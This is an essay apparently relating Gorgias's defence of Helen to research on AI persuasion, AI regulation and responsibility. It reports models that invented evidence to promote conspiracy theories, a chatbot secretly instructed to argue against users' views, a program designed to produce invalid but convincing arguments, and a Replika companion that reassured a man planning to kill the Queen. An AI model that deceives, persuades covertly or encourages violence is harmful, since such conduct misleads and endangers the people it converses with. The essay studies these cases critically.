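### Derrida's pharmacy

Jacques Derrida's essay "Plato's Pharmacy" (1968) casts doubt on whether anyone can tell speech that drugs the soul from speech that doesn't. He begins with the *Phaedrus*, where the god Theuth offers an Egyptian king the invention of writing as a *pharmakon* for memory. The king replies that writing will make people forgetful, because they will rely on marks outside themselves, and will make them seem wise when they are not. Translators tend to have Theuth call writing a "remedy" or "recipe", and Derrida complains that this hides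 the word's other sense, "poison", which a Greek could also hear. He finds the word throughout Plato, used both for the headache cure in the *Charmides* and for the hemlock that kills Socrates. He also quotes the *Encomium* to show that, for Gorgias, speech has this power to cure or poison before anyone asks whether it is true.

Derrida argues that Plato can't separate the good *pharmakon* from the bad one, because the things Plato trusts have the features he dislikes in writing. This goes further than the familiar point that the same drug can cure or kill. For example, Plato prefers living speech to written speech, but he describes living speech as a word written in the learner's soul (276a). If Derrida is right, Gorgias isn't justified in singling out one kind of persuasion as evil, and Helen's accusers can't say that she should have recognised it.

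Two effects can be distinguished, however, even if the same ambiguous word names both. Theuth and the king disagree about what writing will do to people's memories, and they could not disagree unless both knew the difference between remembering and forgetting. One could test the question by comparing two groups of pupils. Derrida might reply that any test ends in a judgement, and that we make judgements in the same language that drugs us. That shows that judges can be wrong, but we can check one judgement against another, although the second may be wrong too.

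In *The Birth of Rhetoric* (1996), Robert Wardy says that Plato separates the healing doctor sharply from the amoral wizard. The book's reviewer in the Bryn Mawr Classical Review (1997) objects that Plato's lawgiver in the *Laws* can't do without enchantment, and cites his doctors for free men, who persuade their patients. Plato contrasts these doctors with the ones who treat slaves (720a-e). A slave's doctor gives an order and hurries off to the next patient, while a free man's doctor questions the patient and his family, explains what he can, and prescribes nothing until the patient agrees. Plato therefore mixes medicine with persuasion, as Derrida would expect, but a patient could easily tell which kind of doctor he had by whether the doctor sought his agreement.

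### Helen's consent

If persuasion is compulsion, the kind of agreement that the free man's doctor waits for is worth nothing. Wardy sees a threat to democracy here. He asks modern admirers of rhetoric, who like to connect it with free assemblies, how a speaker's power to compel a crowd is more democratic than a ruler's use of armed bodyguards. Citizens compelled in this way would not be giving their consent when they voted, and Helen would not have given hers when she decided to leave.

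Trollinger (1990), in *Feminist Criticism of Classical Rhetoric Texts*, objects to how Gorgias defends Helen. Gorgias uses the same verb for a woman whom a man seizes by force in section 7 and for a woman under the influence of speech in section 12. Trollinger quotes Mihoko Suzuki's remark that the defence makes Helen innocent only by treating her as "a passive object", and concludes that Gorgias proves the power of speech by making a woman its victim. In the translation Trollinger uses, speech acts on Helen "against her will". Those words are an editor's guess, but the comparison with seizure doesn't depend on them.

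Sappho had described Helen very differently. In one of her poems, Helen leaves an excellent husband and sails to Troy without a thought for her child or parents, and Sappho offers this as proof that the finest thing on earth is whatever one loves. Blondell thinks that no other ancient text gives Helen so much erotic agency. Trollinger argues that fifth-century Greek writers mostly took it away.

That history is a little oversimplified. Euripides' Hecuba insists that Helen knew what she wanted, and the Persians in Herodotus say that no woman is ever carried off unless she wishes it. Both condemn or dismiss Helen, or women like her, by attributing a will to them. Saying that a woman had a choice was often a way to accuse her, so it isn't surprising that a defender tried to show that Helen had none. Trollinger thinks that Gorgias was using Helen to work out a theory of speech, and didn't mean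 to subjugate anybody.

Greek artists did not always distinguish Helen's abduction from a willing departure. *Abduction / Seduction of Helen*, a university teaching page, pairs an Athenian vase by the painter Makron with a Roman relief to raise the question of whether she was forced or went freely. On the vase, Paris leads her by the wrist, a gesture that painters used for brides as well as captives.

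Lysias wrote *On the Murder of Eratosthenes* for an Athenian who had killed his wife's lover. The speaker says that the law punishes seducers more severely than rapists, because a rapist earns the woman's hatred, while a seducer corrupts her soul and makes her more attached to him than to her husband (32-33). Scholars doubt that he describes the law fairly, but he must have expected the jurors to find the reasoning plausible. Like Gorgias, he blames the persuader for the effect on the woman's soul, but he complains only of the injury to the husband and shows no interest in what the wife wanted.

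Gorgias's comparison of seduction with abduction is right about some cases. If a man gets a woman's agreement by lying about who he is, her agreement doesn't count for much. But if all persuasion is compulsion, an honest suitor who talks a woman into marrying him has abducted her, and she can freely accept only what nobody has urged on her. Excusing Helen because she was deceived doesn't have this consequence. If Paris lied, she may have decided for herself to leave and still have been wronged, because he misled her about what she was choosing. Gorgias doesn't separate deception from compulsion, so he can clear her only by making her helpless.

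## How strongly machines persuade, by experiment

A study of the 1940 American presidential election gave evidence against what textbooks call the hypodermic needle or magic bullet theory, in which a media message goes straight into a passive audience and affects everybody in much the same way. Paul Lazarsfeld, Bernard Berelson and Hazel Gaudet interviewed 600 voters in Erie County, Ohio, every month from May to November, and found that only about 8 percent switched from one party to the other. Most voters paid attention mainly to the side they already favoured, and those who changed their minds late often credited people they knew. Twentieth-century critics of propaganda compared newspapers and radio to an injection, but historians of the field, including J. Michael Sproule, have since doubted that any serious researcher held the theory in so simple a form.

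Researchers can now test Gorgias's comparison of speech to a drug more directly. They use large language models, which are computer programs that learn from huge amounts of text and can converse in writing on almost any subject. The experiments work like drug trials. Researchers ask people for their opinion, randomly assign some of them to chat with a model instructed to change that opinion, give the rest a neutral chat, and then ask everyone again. They can also remove one element of the persuasion at a time to test its effect. If speech in general could compel belief, nearly everyone the model tried to persuade should end up agreeing with it.

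### Ten minutes of argument

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) reports three experiments. British adults rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked by text with one of 19 models for about nine minutes, and rated the statement again. The experiments included more than 91,000 persuasive conversations on 707 issues. On average, people finished 9.4 points closer to the model's side than the control group, or 15.2 points closer if they had disagreed at the start. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move people who initially disagreed by 26.5 points.

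Voters seem harder to persuade when they are choosing between candidates. According to PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions*, a six-minute conversation during an American presidential race shifted support by nearly 4 points out of 100, which is still a lot by the standards of political campaigns. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared seven models with standard campaign advertisements in experiments with 19,145 people and found the models more persuasive.

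These averages are far from compulsion, but they don't show how strongly a speech affected any one hearer. Suppose a hundred people begin at 40 on the scale. The average shift is 10 points if they all move to 50, but also if eighty stay at 40 and twenty go to 90. Nobody is overpowered in the first case, since everyone moves only slightly, while in the second a few people change their views drastically. Gorgias's defence of Helen requires that speech can affect some people that strongly and that she was one of them.

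There is some evidence that such hearers exist. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) asked people to report their belief after every message from a model. Of the 84 people whose reports they sorted, 44 hardly moved and 40 moved a long way early on, then drifted partly back. The sample is small, and the sorting method produces groups whether or not there is a sharp gap between them. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) describes a single, more striking case, a participant who was 49 percent confident that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour. After a model argued for this with invented evidence, the participant's confidence rose to 99 percent. It fell to 10 percent after a second conversation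 corrected the false claims.

A trial can show whether a stronger speaker persuades people whom a weaker one would not have, but it cannot show directly whether the people who were persuaded could have resisted, because each of them hears the argument only once and the researchers see only what happened.

### Champions and canvassers

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested AI systems against skilled, motivated people. One group was the best performers from a four-round persuasion tournament among 1,154 members of the public. Another was professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had typically had about 10,000 conversations each in their careers. The third was 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and could win £1,000. Later, 43 of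 the debaters received a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in conversations they had lost.

| Persuader | Average shift, in points out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI held to human speed and length | about 9.7 |
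| AI without those limits | about 13 to 14 |

No individual human did reliably better than the unrestricted AI. Among people who had opposed the position they heard argued, 48 percent of those who talked with the AI ended up supporting it, against at most 34 percent for any of the human groups. So at least about one opponent in seven would have resisted good human persuaders but yielded to the AI. A defender of Helen could use this result, because it suggests that resisting one suitor is poor evidence that a person could have resisted a better speaker. But the best persuader anyone has measured still failed to convert about half of its opponents, so skilled speech is not irresistible in general, though it might be for some hearers.

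Gorgias also assumed that a persuaded soul will act. The same researchers tested this by giving people a £1 bonus and letting them donate any of it to Save the Children. Compared with a control group, people gave about 7 pence more after talking with a canvasser and about 21 pence more after talking with the AI. Machines can therefore change what people do as well as what they believe. But the stakes were very small, and Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier work in which conversations dense with information changed attitudes well but did less to produce political action.

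Most of the effect on opinion also wore off. When the researchers went back to the participants five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and they could no longer detect any effect from the human persuaders. This fading makes it harder to change a country's politics with one conversation, but Paris needed Helen to stay persuaded only until they had sailed.

### Facts, stories and knowledge of the hearer

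The AI's advantage seems to come mostly from the amount of information it supplies. The debaters took a minute and a half to write a reply of about 54 words, whereas the AI produced nearly 300 words in under a second. When the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as a human, the number of checkable claims in a conversation fell from about 37 to about 12, and the coached debaters were as persuasive as the AI.

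In their 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues gave the models eight strategies and found that an instruction to supply facts and evidence worked best. Storytelling, appeals to the hearer's moral values and sympathetic listening all did less well. Plato's ideal speaker in the *Phaedrus* matches each speech to a kind of soul, but giving the models details of a person's opinions, age and politics improved their persuasiveness by less than one point. These details may be a poor substitute for knowing someone's soul, but the result is still some evidence against the idea that persuasion depends mainly on studying the listener.

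Facts may also explain how a model weakened people's belief in conspiracy theories. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), a model argued with 2,190 people who believed in a conspiracy theory. Their belief fell by about 20 percent and was still lower two months later. This surprised many psychologists, who had thought that such beliefs meet psychological needs and so resist evidence. But the study left open whether the change came from the evidence, the machine's politeness, its reputation for neutrality, or the flattering experience of receiving close attention.

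The same three researchers then removed these ingredients one by one. In the main experiment of Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, believers began at about 80 on a scale of 0 to 100, and their belief fell as follows:

| What the model did | Fall in belief, in points |
|---|---|
| Argued against the theory with evidence | 10.9 |
| Gave relevant facts without trying to persuade | 11.6 |
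| Argued with evidence, after a warning that it would try to change people's minds | 9.1 |
| Argued with evidence, in what people understood to be a debate | 11.9 |
| Argued with evidence, in about half as many words | 13.8 |
| Tried to persuade without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |

Only the last version did clearly worse. Most groups had about 130 people, so differences of a few points among the other versions could have gone unnoticed. Without facts, the model told more stories and appealed more to empathy, and 5.7 percent of believers went from thinking the theory was probably true to thinking it was probably false, compared with 16.5 percent when the model used facts. Who is talking also seems to matter little, since *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs* reports that the method works even on people who think the AI is human.

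This fits poorly with the view that speech changes belief through pleasure and emotion, which Segal and Futter attribute to Gorgias in different ways. Gorgias starts his list of kinds of speech with poetry and spells, but the astronomers of section 13 look like his better example of speech that changes opinions. He could fairly object that people reading a screen alone don't hear a voice, a rhythm or the rest of the crowd weeping, and that sentimental anecdotes written by a model on request are weaker than Euripides's tragedies.

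The experiments also suggest that answering back does not always protect a listener. In 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues found that a conversation persuaded people 41 to 52 percent more than a short written message from the same model. Someone who raises an objection gives the speaker a chance to answer it, and a model can always produce a reply. Questioning protects a listener when the speaker runs out of answers, as the people Socrates questioned usually did.

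### Artful and untrue

If models persuade mostly by making factual claims, then these conversations look more like informing than overpowering, though the claims don't have to be true. In the 2025 experiments, fact-checking software judged 81 percent of the models' claims accurate, but the methods that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. One version of OpenAI's GPT-4o made accurate claims 62 percent of the time when instructed to supply information, and 78 percent of the time under other instructions. Falsehood itself did not seem to help, since one model became no more persuasive when the researchers told it to make up evidence. Accuracy probably fell because a model that has to produce a great many claims runs short of true ones.

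Gorgias took his example of artful but untrue speech from the law courts. In experiments on conspiracy theories, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues tested how much truth matters when the skill is the same. They asked participants to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then had a model that was allowed to lie argue for or against it. In the experiment with standard GPT-4o, arguing against the theory lowered belief by 12.9 points and arguing for it raised belief by 11.9, and the difference was not reliable. Participants rated the arguments for the theories as stronger and more informative than the arguments against them, although nearly all the theories were false.

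The truth did have some advantages. In another experiment, 16 percent of people moved 40 points or more when the model argued against the theory, but only 7 percent did when it argued in favour. Corrections afterwards brought belief below its starting level. When the researchers instructed the model to use only accurate claims, it could still lower belief by 11 points but raise it by only 4.6. So a speaker who has to stick to the truth is much better at removing a false belief than at creating one. A speaker who can lie doesn't have this limit, because the hearer can't tell which claims are false.

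In section 13 of the *Encomium*, Gorgias makes a stronger claim, that persuasion moulds the soul as it wishes. If so, speech should move people equally well in any direction. In the study *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes*, models tried to either strengthen or weaken people's political views. The conversations made people less confident in their views for up to 21 days, but there was no sign that they could make anyone more confident. Perhaps people have already heard most of the arguments for the views they hold. The participants in the conspiracy experiments, who could be moved both ways, had started out unsure.

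### The lying machine

Some researchers had set out to build a mechanical sophist well before chatbots became fluent. A conference paper, *Persuasion technology through mechanical sophistry* (2008), proposed giving computers the power to produce "illusory arguments", which persuade by exploiting predictable mistakes in human reasoning. Clark and Bringsjord (2024), in *Illusory Arguments by Artificial Agents*, describe the program that came out of this idea in 2010, which they call the lying machine. It builds an argument in roughly four steps:

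1. It stores information about the world separately from information about what its audience believes.
2. Given a conclusion to argue for, it works out by correct logic whether the conclusion follows from the audience's beliefs.
3. It also works out whether the audience would *think* the conclusion follows, using a psychological theory on which people reason by picturing the situations that would make a statement true and tend to overlook what would make it false.
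4. It searches the possible chains of reasoning for the one that people should find easiest to follow, and puts that chain into English.

Some of the easiest inferences to make are invalid. Suppose that exactly one of two statements about a hand of cards is true: "if there is a king, there is an ace" and "if there is no king, there is an ace". Nearly everyone concludes that there is an ace, since there must either be a king or not be one. But one of the statements is false, and an if-then statement is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false, so there is no ace.

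The machine can produce an argument about something practical in which a step like this is hard to notice. For example, the audience first accepts that at least one of two statements is true: if Cindy has had COVID-19, she is little threat to others, or if she has been vaccinated, she is little threat to others. The argument then adds that she has had the disease or the vaccine, and concludes that she is little threat and needs no mask. This sounds fine, but the conclusion doesn't follow, because she may have had only the disease when only the statement about the vaccine is true.

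Clark tested the machine in two experiments. Intuition leads to the right answer on half of the reasoning problems and to the wrong answer on the other half. Clark measured the gap in accuracy between the two halves, and a wide gap means that people gave the intuitive answer even when it was wrong. In the first experiment, the gap was 22.2 percent for people working alone, 32.1 percent for people judging hand-written arguments that were both invalid and unintuitive, and 68.3 percent for people judging the machine's arguments. In the second experiment, people had to choose between the machine's argument and an opposing one. The gap was still 54.8 percent, even though the opposing argument was valid on the problems where intuition fails. The participants remained confident throughout.

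This is good evidence for Futter's suggestion that a speaker can make a conclusion seem to fit its premises whether or not it does. It also shows that a valid argument on the other side doesn't always undo the effect. But the researchers chose problems on which intuition is known to fail, so the valid arguments were counterintuitive and may just have been hard to follow. Participants couldn't question either arguer. People with no stake in a puzzle about playing cards may also think less hard about it than Helen would about leaving Sparta.

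### Covert persuasion in everyday use

Almost all of these experiments pay people to engage with an argument. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion without that requirement. They built a chatbot for everyday use and gave 3,160 American voters four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot had secret instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. The other groups used an ordinary version, and at the end some of them had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

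The researchers then treated the answers as votes on a payment of $1,500 a month. The open conversation moved 21 more people in every hundred to the chatbot's side. Eight weeks of covert argument moved 1 in every hundred, too few to distinguish from zero, though a finer scale detected a very small effect.

One reason the covert method persuaded people less than the open conversation is that the chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4 percent of conversations, and 40 percent of the people it was supposed to persuade never saw the subject come up. That can't be the only reason, because people whose habits gave the chatbot more than twice as many openings were no more persuaded. A passing remark in a conversation about household bills is also a weak argument. The comparison is slightly unfair to the covert method, since people answered the questions straight after the open conversation,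 whereas a covert remark might have been weeks old. Among users who had given the chatbot an opening within the previous day, the covert effect was about three times as large, but still less than a third of the open one.

In this experiment, the open conversation persuaded people about ten times as much as the covert one, even though they rated it far more likely to be an attempt to persuade them. This contrasts with Gorgias's claim that speech does its work with the least visible of bodies. Users of the covert version also found the chatbot slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

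### Are people vigilant?

The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argues in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020) that people are much harder to fool than Gorgias or the critics of propaganda supposed. If listeners were easy to mislead, he reasons, they would have lost so much by listening that humans would have stopped communicating long ago. So people must protect themselves, by comparing what they hear with what they already believe, considering who the speaker is and whether that person has been right before, and looking at the reasons given. Mercier thinks this explains why most propaganda and advertising achieves so little.

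A good deal of the evidence counts against Gorgias's picture of a soul that speech simply enters and stamps, and against the claim that persuasion in general compels. People respond much more to reasons than to stories, whereas a drug doesn't work better when it comes with evidence. People also give up new false beliefs when someone corrects them, and they ignore most of what a chatbot slips into a conversation about something else.

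The experiments support Mercier less well on whether people consider who is speaking. Warning conspiracy believers that the model would try to change their minds made little difference. *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages* (Hedrih, 2026) reports an experiment with over 1,500 Americans in which messages about public policy were just as persuasive when labelled as written by AI, although most people believed the label. Mercier could answer that this is sensible, since an argument is no worse because a machine wrote it. But a warning that a speaker wants to win ought to make people check the speaker's facts more carefully, and there is little sign that they can. In the contest between AI and human experts, Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no connection between how many of a persuader's claims were false and whether people felt that the persuader had lied or made things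 up.

So people seem to be fairly good at noticing whether a speaker has given them reasons, but poor at noticing whether the reasons are true. This is because they can judge whether a claim is relevant by thinking about it, but need outside information to tell whether it is accurate. Gorgias's remark in section 11 that most people have only opinion to go on fits this result better than his comparison with drugs does. Someone who hears 37 factual claims in a quarter of an hour is in this position. She can follow the argument carefully, ask good questions, change her mind for what look like good reasons, and still be wrong. If Paris persuaded Helen in this way, she was not compelled, but she has a good claim that she was deceived.

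## Who is to blame when a machine persuades

In the *Encomium*, Gorgias clears Helen and blames the man who persuaded her. If a chatbot had talked her into leaving, it isn't obvious whom he could blame. Writers on persuasive AI often mention the sophists, but none seems to have applied the *Encomium*'s argument about blame to a machine.

### Sophists in general

Most of the comparisons start from Plato. Hall's *Plato, Rhetorical Art, ChatGPT, and The Sophist in the Machine* (2023) approaches the chatbot through the *Phaedrus*. Fortune (2026) and Lvovsky, in *The Speaking Kind; or Return of the Pharmakon*, both take up the word *pharmakon*, but they draw on what Plato and Derrida said about writing rather than what Gorgias said about speech. Lvovsky comes closer to the *Encomium* by borrowing Derrida's point that living speech is both valuable and dangerous because it adapts to the listener.

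*Illusory Arguments by Artificial Agents* treats machines as heirs of the sophists in general and defines sophistry as invalid reasoning that persuades, but Helen's defence doesn't depend on whether Paris reasoned badly. Dorthonion's *Week 4*, a set of course notes on Plato's *Gorgias*, is closest in wording, since it mentions "persuasive compulsion" and places AI alongside the debate over whether guns or people kill people. That debate resembles the one about the boxing teacher, and it leaves out the person harmed.

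### Arguers for hire

Floridi (2024), in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, uses *hypersuasion* to mean AI's pervasive ability to limit and shape people's capacity to decide freely, by guiding their thoughts, emotions and actions in directions algorithms have set in advance. This sounds like the power Barnes finds in the *Encomium*, where speech can affect a listener in any way, but many of Floridi's examples are systems that choose which news people see, or suggest a film, a school or a job. Such a system can change someone's life without arguing for anything. The nearest equivalent in the myth would be a servant who decided which guests Helen met.

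In *Sophistry on steroids*, McKenna (2025) thinks Floridi is too alarmed. The experiments available to McKenna had found AI roughly as persuasive as people, and more so when it knew the age and politics, for example, of the people it was trying to persuade. Like Mercier, McKenna expected human vigilance to keep machines from doing much better. The contests with champion debaters have since gone against that forecast, and *The Epistemic Costs of Super-Persuasive AI* predicts persuasive abilities far beyond the human level. McKenna's main argument is unaffected, because it doesn't depend on machines being better persuaders than people.

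McKenna considers a favourable case, in which a machine gives genuine arguments for a conclusion that its owners sincerely hold, and sets aside liars and propagandists. He sees no reason to think it irrational to be persuaded by such a machine. Someone who thinks over good arguments for lower taxes and changes her mind has responded to evidence, and she might have done worse by asking an ill-informed friend.

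McKenna also compares language models to sophists. A human persuader has something at stake, because he either believes what he says or has to look as if he does. A language model will argue that eating meat is wrong and then, for the next person, that it is fine. McKenna therefore calls it an arguer for hire, and likens it to the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's bullshitter, who doesn't care whether what he says is true. But this indifference isn't clearly a fault, because, as McKenna admits, people with a stake in the outcome are the ones with a reason to lie, and Paris had a very large stake in persuading Helen.

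McKenna worries most about the supply of arguments. Nobody can think of every argument on a question, so people depend on one another for arguments, and they think well only if the arguments in circulation fairly represent the different sides. McKenna calls this circulation the "marketplace of arguments". AI can add huge numbers of arguments to it within minutes, and only a few companies can afford to build the machines. Those companies could end up deciding which arguments most people encounter, and this could do harm even if they meant well. Benn and Lazar, in *What's Wrong with Automated Influence*, had already argued something similar about AI that uses people's data to target them. They think that objections about privacy, exploitation and manipulation are stronger when aimed at the whole structure than at single encounters.

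Gorgias would have recognised the complaint about a one-sided supply of arguments. He opens by objecting that the poets all condemn Helen, and his speech gives the other side. So an arguer for hire can correct a one-sided supply as well as create one. Athens had many competing sophists, but the good ones were expensive, whereas a chatbot will argue either side for anyone who asks. McKenna shows that a few owners could skew the supply, but doesn't show that they have. The possibility is still a good reason to watch them.

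McKenna's argument also suggests an excuse that the *Encomium* lacks. Suppose a woman hears ten sound arguments for leaving home and none for staying. Nobody has told her anything false, and no single argument was strong enough to compel her, so she can't plead deception or compulsion in the usual sense. She has still been misled about how the reasons balance. How far this excuses her depends on how easily she could have found the other side, which Helen could have heard from almost anyone in Sparta.

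### Arguments that survive opposition

Sarra offers a way to judge a speech apart from its effect. *Persuasion*, in Sarra's usage, is the psychological fact that someone has come to agree, and it is all that advertisers and propagandists need. *Persuasiveness* is a quality of the argument itself, shown when it withstands rational objections in a particular dispute. An argument can have either without the other, as with Palamedes' defence, which was persuasive in this sense but persuaded nobody. Sarra adds that persuasiveness gives us grounds for criticising people who reject a tested argument in favour of an opinion they have never tested.

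Gorgias looks only at persuasion. We could use Sarra's distinction to ask whether Paris's speech would have held up if Menelaus had been there to answer it. This seems a better question than whether Helen agreed, though we would learn more from it about the speech than about her.

Sarra thinks machines may become capable of both. A legal argument has to start from opinions people already accept, and a language model can find the ones that occur most often in a huge body of text. Sarra worries that this will make people think more alike. Aristotle also counts the opinions of the wise as accepted opinions, and a count of what people write most often could easily miss them.

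Surviving opposition proves little if the opposition was weak. The lying machine often persuaded people even against a valid argument, so we can't judge which argument survived by the audience's reaction. And if McKenna is right about supply, the same few companies may provide both the arguments and the objections. *The Epistemic Costs of Super-Persuasive AI* reaches the gloomier conclusion that once very persuasive arguments are everywhere and aren't reliably true, people lose their justification for beliefs they formed by listening to arguments.

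### A persuader without intentions

On the usual definition, persuading is something people do on purpose. In McKenna's example, someone defers so completely to a political commentator that merely learning his opinion changes hers. He has influenced her without persuading her. Sarra also finds it hard to leave intention out of the definition, because then anything people did after receiving a message could count as the result of persuasion.

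If machines have no intentions, it seems to follow that they can't persuade. McKenna considers three ways round this. We could loosen the definition, argue that machines do have intentions, or treat AI as a technology like radio, which other people use to persuade. McKenna chooses the last and looks for the intention in the "purveyors" of the technology. Adapting a definition from Mitchell and Douglas, McKenna suggests that a purveyor rationally persuades someone when:

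1. the purveyor uses the technology to bring her to adopt an attitude;
2. the purveyor does this by having the technology give her reasons;
3. she adopts the attitude because of those reasons;
4. the purveyor intends all of this.

This works well for the chatbot that secretly argued against a basic income, because the researchers wrote its instructions. They were in Paris's position and used the machine as their messenger. It works less well for a general-purpose chatbot, whose owners can't know what each user will ask. McKenna suggests that such owners may still intend the user to adopt some attitude or other for some reason. But an intention that vague can hardly make them guilty of a particular result, such as the end of a user's marriage.

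The company might use the defence that Plato gives Gorgias, that it only supplied a skill, as a boxing teacher does. If a political campaign misuses the company's model, this defence is about as good as it was for Gorgias. But if the model persuades someone without any such customer, there is no pupil to blame, because the model is not a moral agent. Hinton (2025), in *Towards an Ethos of Machines*, uses the term *zero persona* for the creators, owners and operators whose choices shape a machine's words. Their share of the blame depends on how much control they have over what the machine does, which Hinton leaves open.

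Blame might instead return to the hearer, since users help produce the speech that persuades them. Hinton observes that a user can choose the kind of character a chatbot plays, so the audience partly creates the speaker. Hinton mentions an extreme case, in which Michelle Huang trained a model on her childhood diaries and then talked with it. If the model had talked her into something, Isocrates's picture of a person arguing with herself would fit better than Gorgias's picture of speech as a powerful lord.

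Most users don't know that they help shape what a chatbot says to them. Kremidas-Courtney (2026), in *What spy recruitment theory tells us about the risk of conversational AI*, describes a scientific review of how chatbots feed delusions. The review found that chatbots mirror a user's word choice and sentence length. A user may therefore mistake her own opinion, repeated by the chatbot, for independent support. She is partly the source of the speech, but that doesn't make her guilty if she has been fooled about where it came from.

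Perhaps nobody is to blame. Floridi discusses this possibility, usually called the "responsibility gap", and thinks we may need to distribute responsibility among the people who design, develop, deploy and operate a system. He also expects new thinking about strict liability, the legal rule that makes people pay for harm whether or not they were at fault. Strict liability can compensate a victim without establishing who did wrong.

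Gorgias could accept that nobody is to blame when a machine persuades. He blames no one when he attributes Helen's voyage to fortune, or to love as a disease. Her excuse depends on what the speech did to her, not on whether anyone intended it. A man who kills his friend because a machine invented evidence of an attack is as badly deceived as one whose enemy invented it. He isn't guilty just because there is no guilty persuader, but he still has to show that he wasn't careless in believing the evidence.

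### The European ban on manipulation

The European Union's AI Act makes companies responsible for some kinds of machine persuasion. Paragraph 1(a) of *Article 5* bans AI systems that use subliminal techniques or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". The ban applies if the aim or effect is to materially distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. Under the provisional wording reproduced in Algolia's *Article 5*, which differs slightly from the adopted text, the technique must also lead someone to a decision she would not otherwise have taken. It must cause, or be likely to cause, significant harm to her or someone else. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that the ban binds both the companies that provide a system and those that use it.

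The European Commission's *Recital 29*, which explains the ban, covers techniques that people don't notice, as well as techniques that they notice but "can still be deceived" by or "are not able to control or resist". So the legislators recognised both deception and compulsion, and unlike Gorgias they treated them as alternatives.

EU lawmakers also assumed that some persuasion does not compel its hearers, which Gorgias denies. If all persuasion did, a ban on compelling people would threaten every advertisement and election speech. Recital 29 of the EU AI Act spares ordinary lawful advertising, along with lawful medical practices such as psychological treatment with the patient's explicit consent. The boundary is still not very clear, since the recital opens with a warning that manipulative techniques can be used "to persuade persons to engage in unwanted behaviours".

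Several of the conditions don't separate manipulation from legitimate persuasion. Any successful argument may lead to a decision that the hearer would not otherwise have made, and honest advice sometimes does serious harm. The distinction therefore depends on what impairs a person's ability to make an informed decision. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) gives a common account. A rational persuader argues openly, so the hearer understands why she changed her mind and stands by the change, whereas a manipulator secretly exploits a weakness, and his victim feels "played" if she finds out.

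This account fits an image that flashes by too fast to see, but it fits less well when a chatbot argues openly and gets some of its facts wrong, as the most persuasive models tended to. The hearer then understands why she changed her mind, and the ban may not protect her. If the company trained its model to be convincing and the errors were only a by-product, it is doubtful that anyone used a "purposefully" deceptive technique.

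The legislators were stricter with companies about intention than McKenna's definition of persuasion would be. Under Recital 29, a company need not have intended significant harm, as long as the harm results from the manipulation. The recital makes some allowance when the distortion comes from outside factors that the company could not reasonably have foreseen. A company may therefore have to answer for an effect that it didn't want but should have expected, which narrows the responsibility gap without attributing intention to the machine.

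McKenna expects any such rules to start new quarrels. Suppose public health officials use chatbots to persuade hesitant parents to vaccinate their children. Parents who think the vaccine does more harm than good will call this manipulation and dispute the chatbots' claims. A rule against deception can't settle that dispute, because someone has to decide whether the claims are true before applying the rule.

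Article 5 restrains the persuader, which addresses only half of Gorgias's verdict. It doesn't help a court judge a person who endangered someone else by acting on a machine's words.

### The crossbow at Windsor

An English judge had to sentence such a person in 2023. On Christmas Day 2021, a police officer had arrested Jaswant Singh Chail, who was nineteen, in the private grounds of Windsor Castle. Chail was wearing a metal mask and carrying a loaded crossbow, and he said that he was there to kill the Queen. He later pleaded guilty to an offence under the Treason Act, to having an offensive weapon and to making threats to kill. Hilliard (2023), in *Sentencing Remarks of Mr Justice Hilliard*, sets out the conversations that Chail had beforehand with a companion he had created on an app called Replika and named Sarai:

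| Date in 2021 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Early in the year | Chail forms the plan, mainly to avenge the 1919 massacre at Amritsar |
| 9 November | He buys the crossbow |
| 2 December | He joins Replika |
| 11 December | He writes that he will probably die; the chatbot answers that his purpose is to live |
| 13 December | He asks whether he is mad, delusional or insecure; the chatbot answers that it doesn't think so |
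| 22 December | He asks whether he could go after his target earlier than planned; the chatbot reassures him |
| 24 December | He writes that he will die the next day; the chatbot answers that it would never let that happen, but agrees that they will be united in death |

The chatbot, Sarai, can't have given Chail the idea, since he had the plan and the weapon before he joined the app, but it may have strengthened his resolve. Dr Brown, a psychiatrist who treated him, thought a lonely, depressed and suicidal man would have been particularly vulnerable to its encouragement. Professor Blackwood, whom the prosecution instructed, agreed that its supportive programming may have reinforced his intentions, but thought Chail's circumstances explained the offences without making him less responsible for them. Chail told Brown that Sarai and the other figures he took for angels had encouraged him but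 had never told him to kill the Queen.

Hilliard decided that Chail had become psychotic by Christmas Day and believed, among other delusions, that he could communicate through the chatbot with a being he would join after death. Hilliard nevertheless found Chail's responsibility "still significant", because before he became ill he had thought of killing the Queen and had applied for military and police jobs to get closer to her. On the treason charge, Hilliard started at 80 months, reduced this to 66 for mental disorder, and then took off a third for the guilty plea. He reduced the figures for the other two charges by about a sixth for the same disorder. He made no separate reduction for the chatbot's encouragement. The total was nine years, which Chail would begin in a secure hospital, with a further five years on licence.

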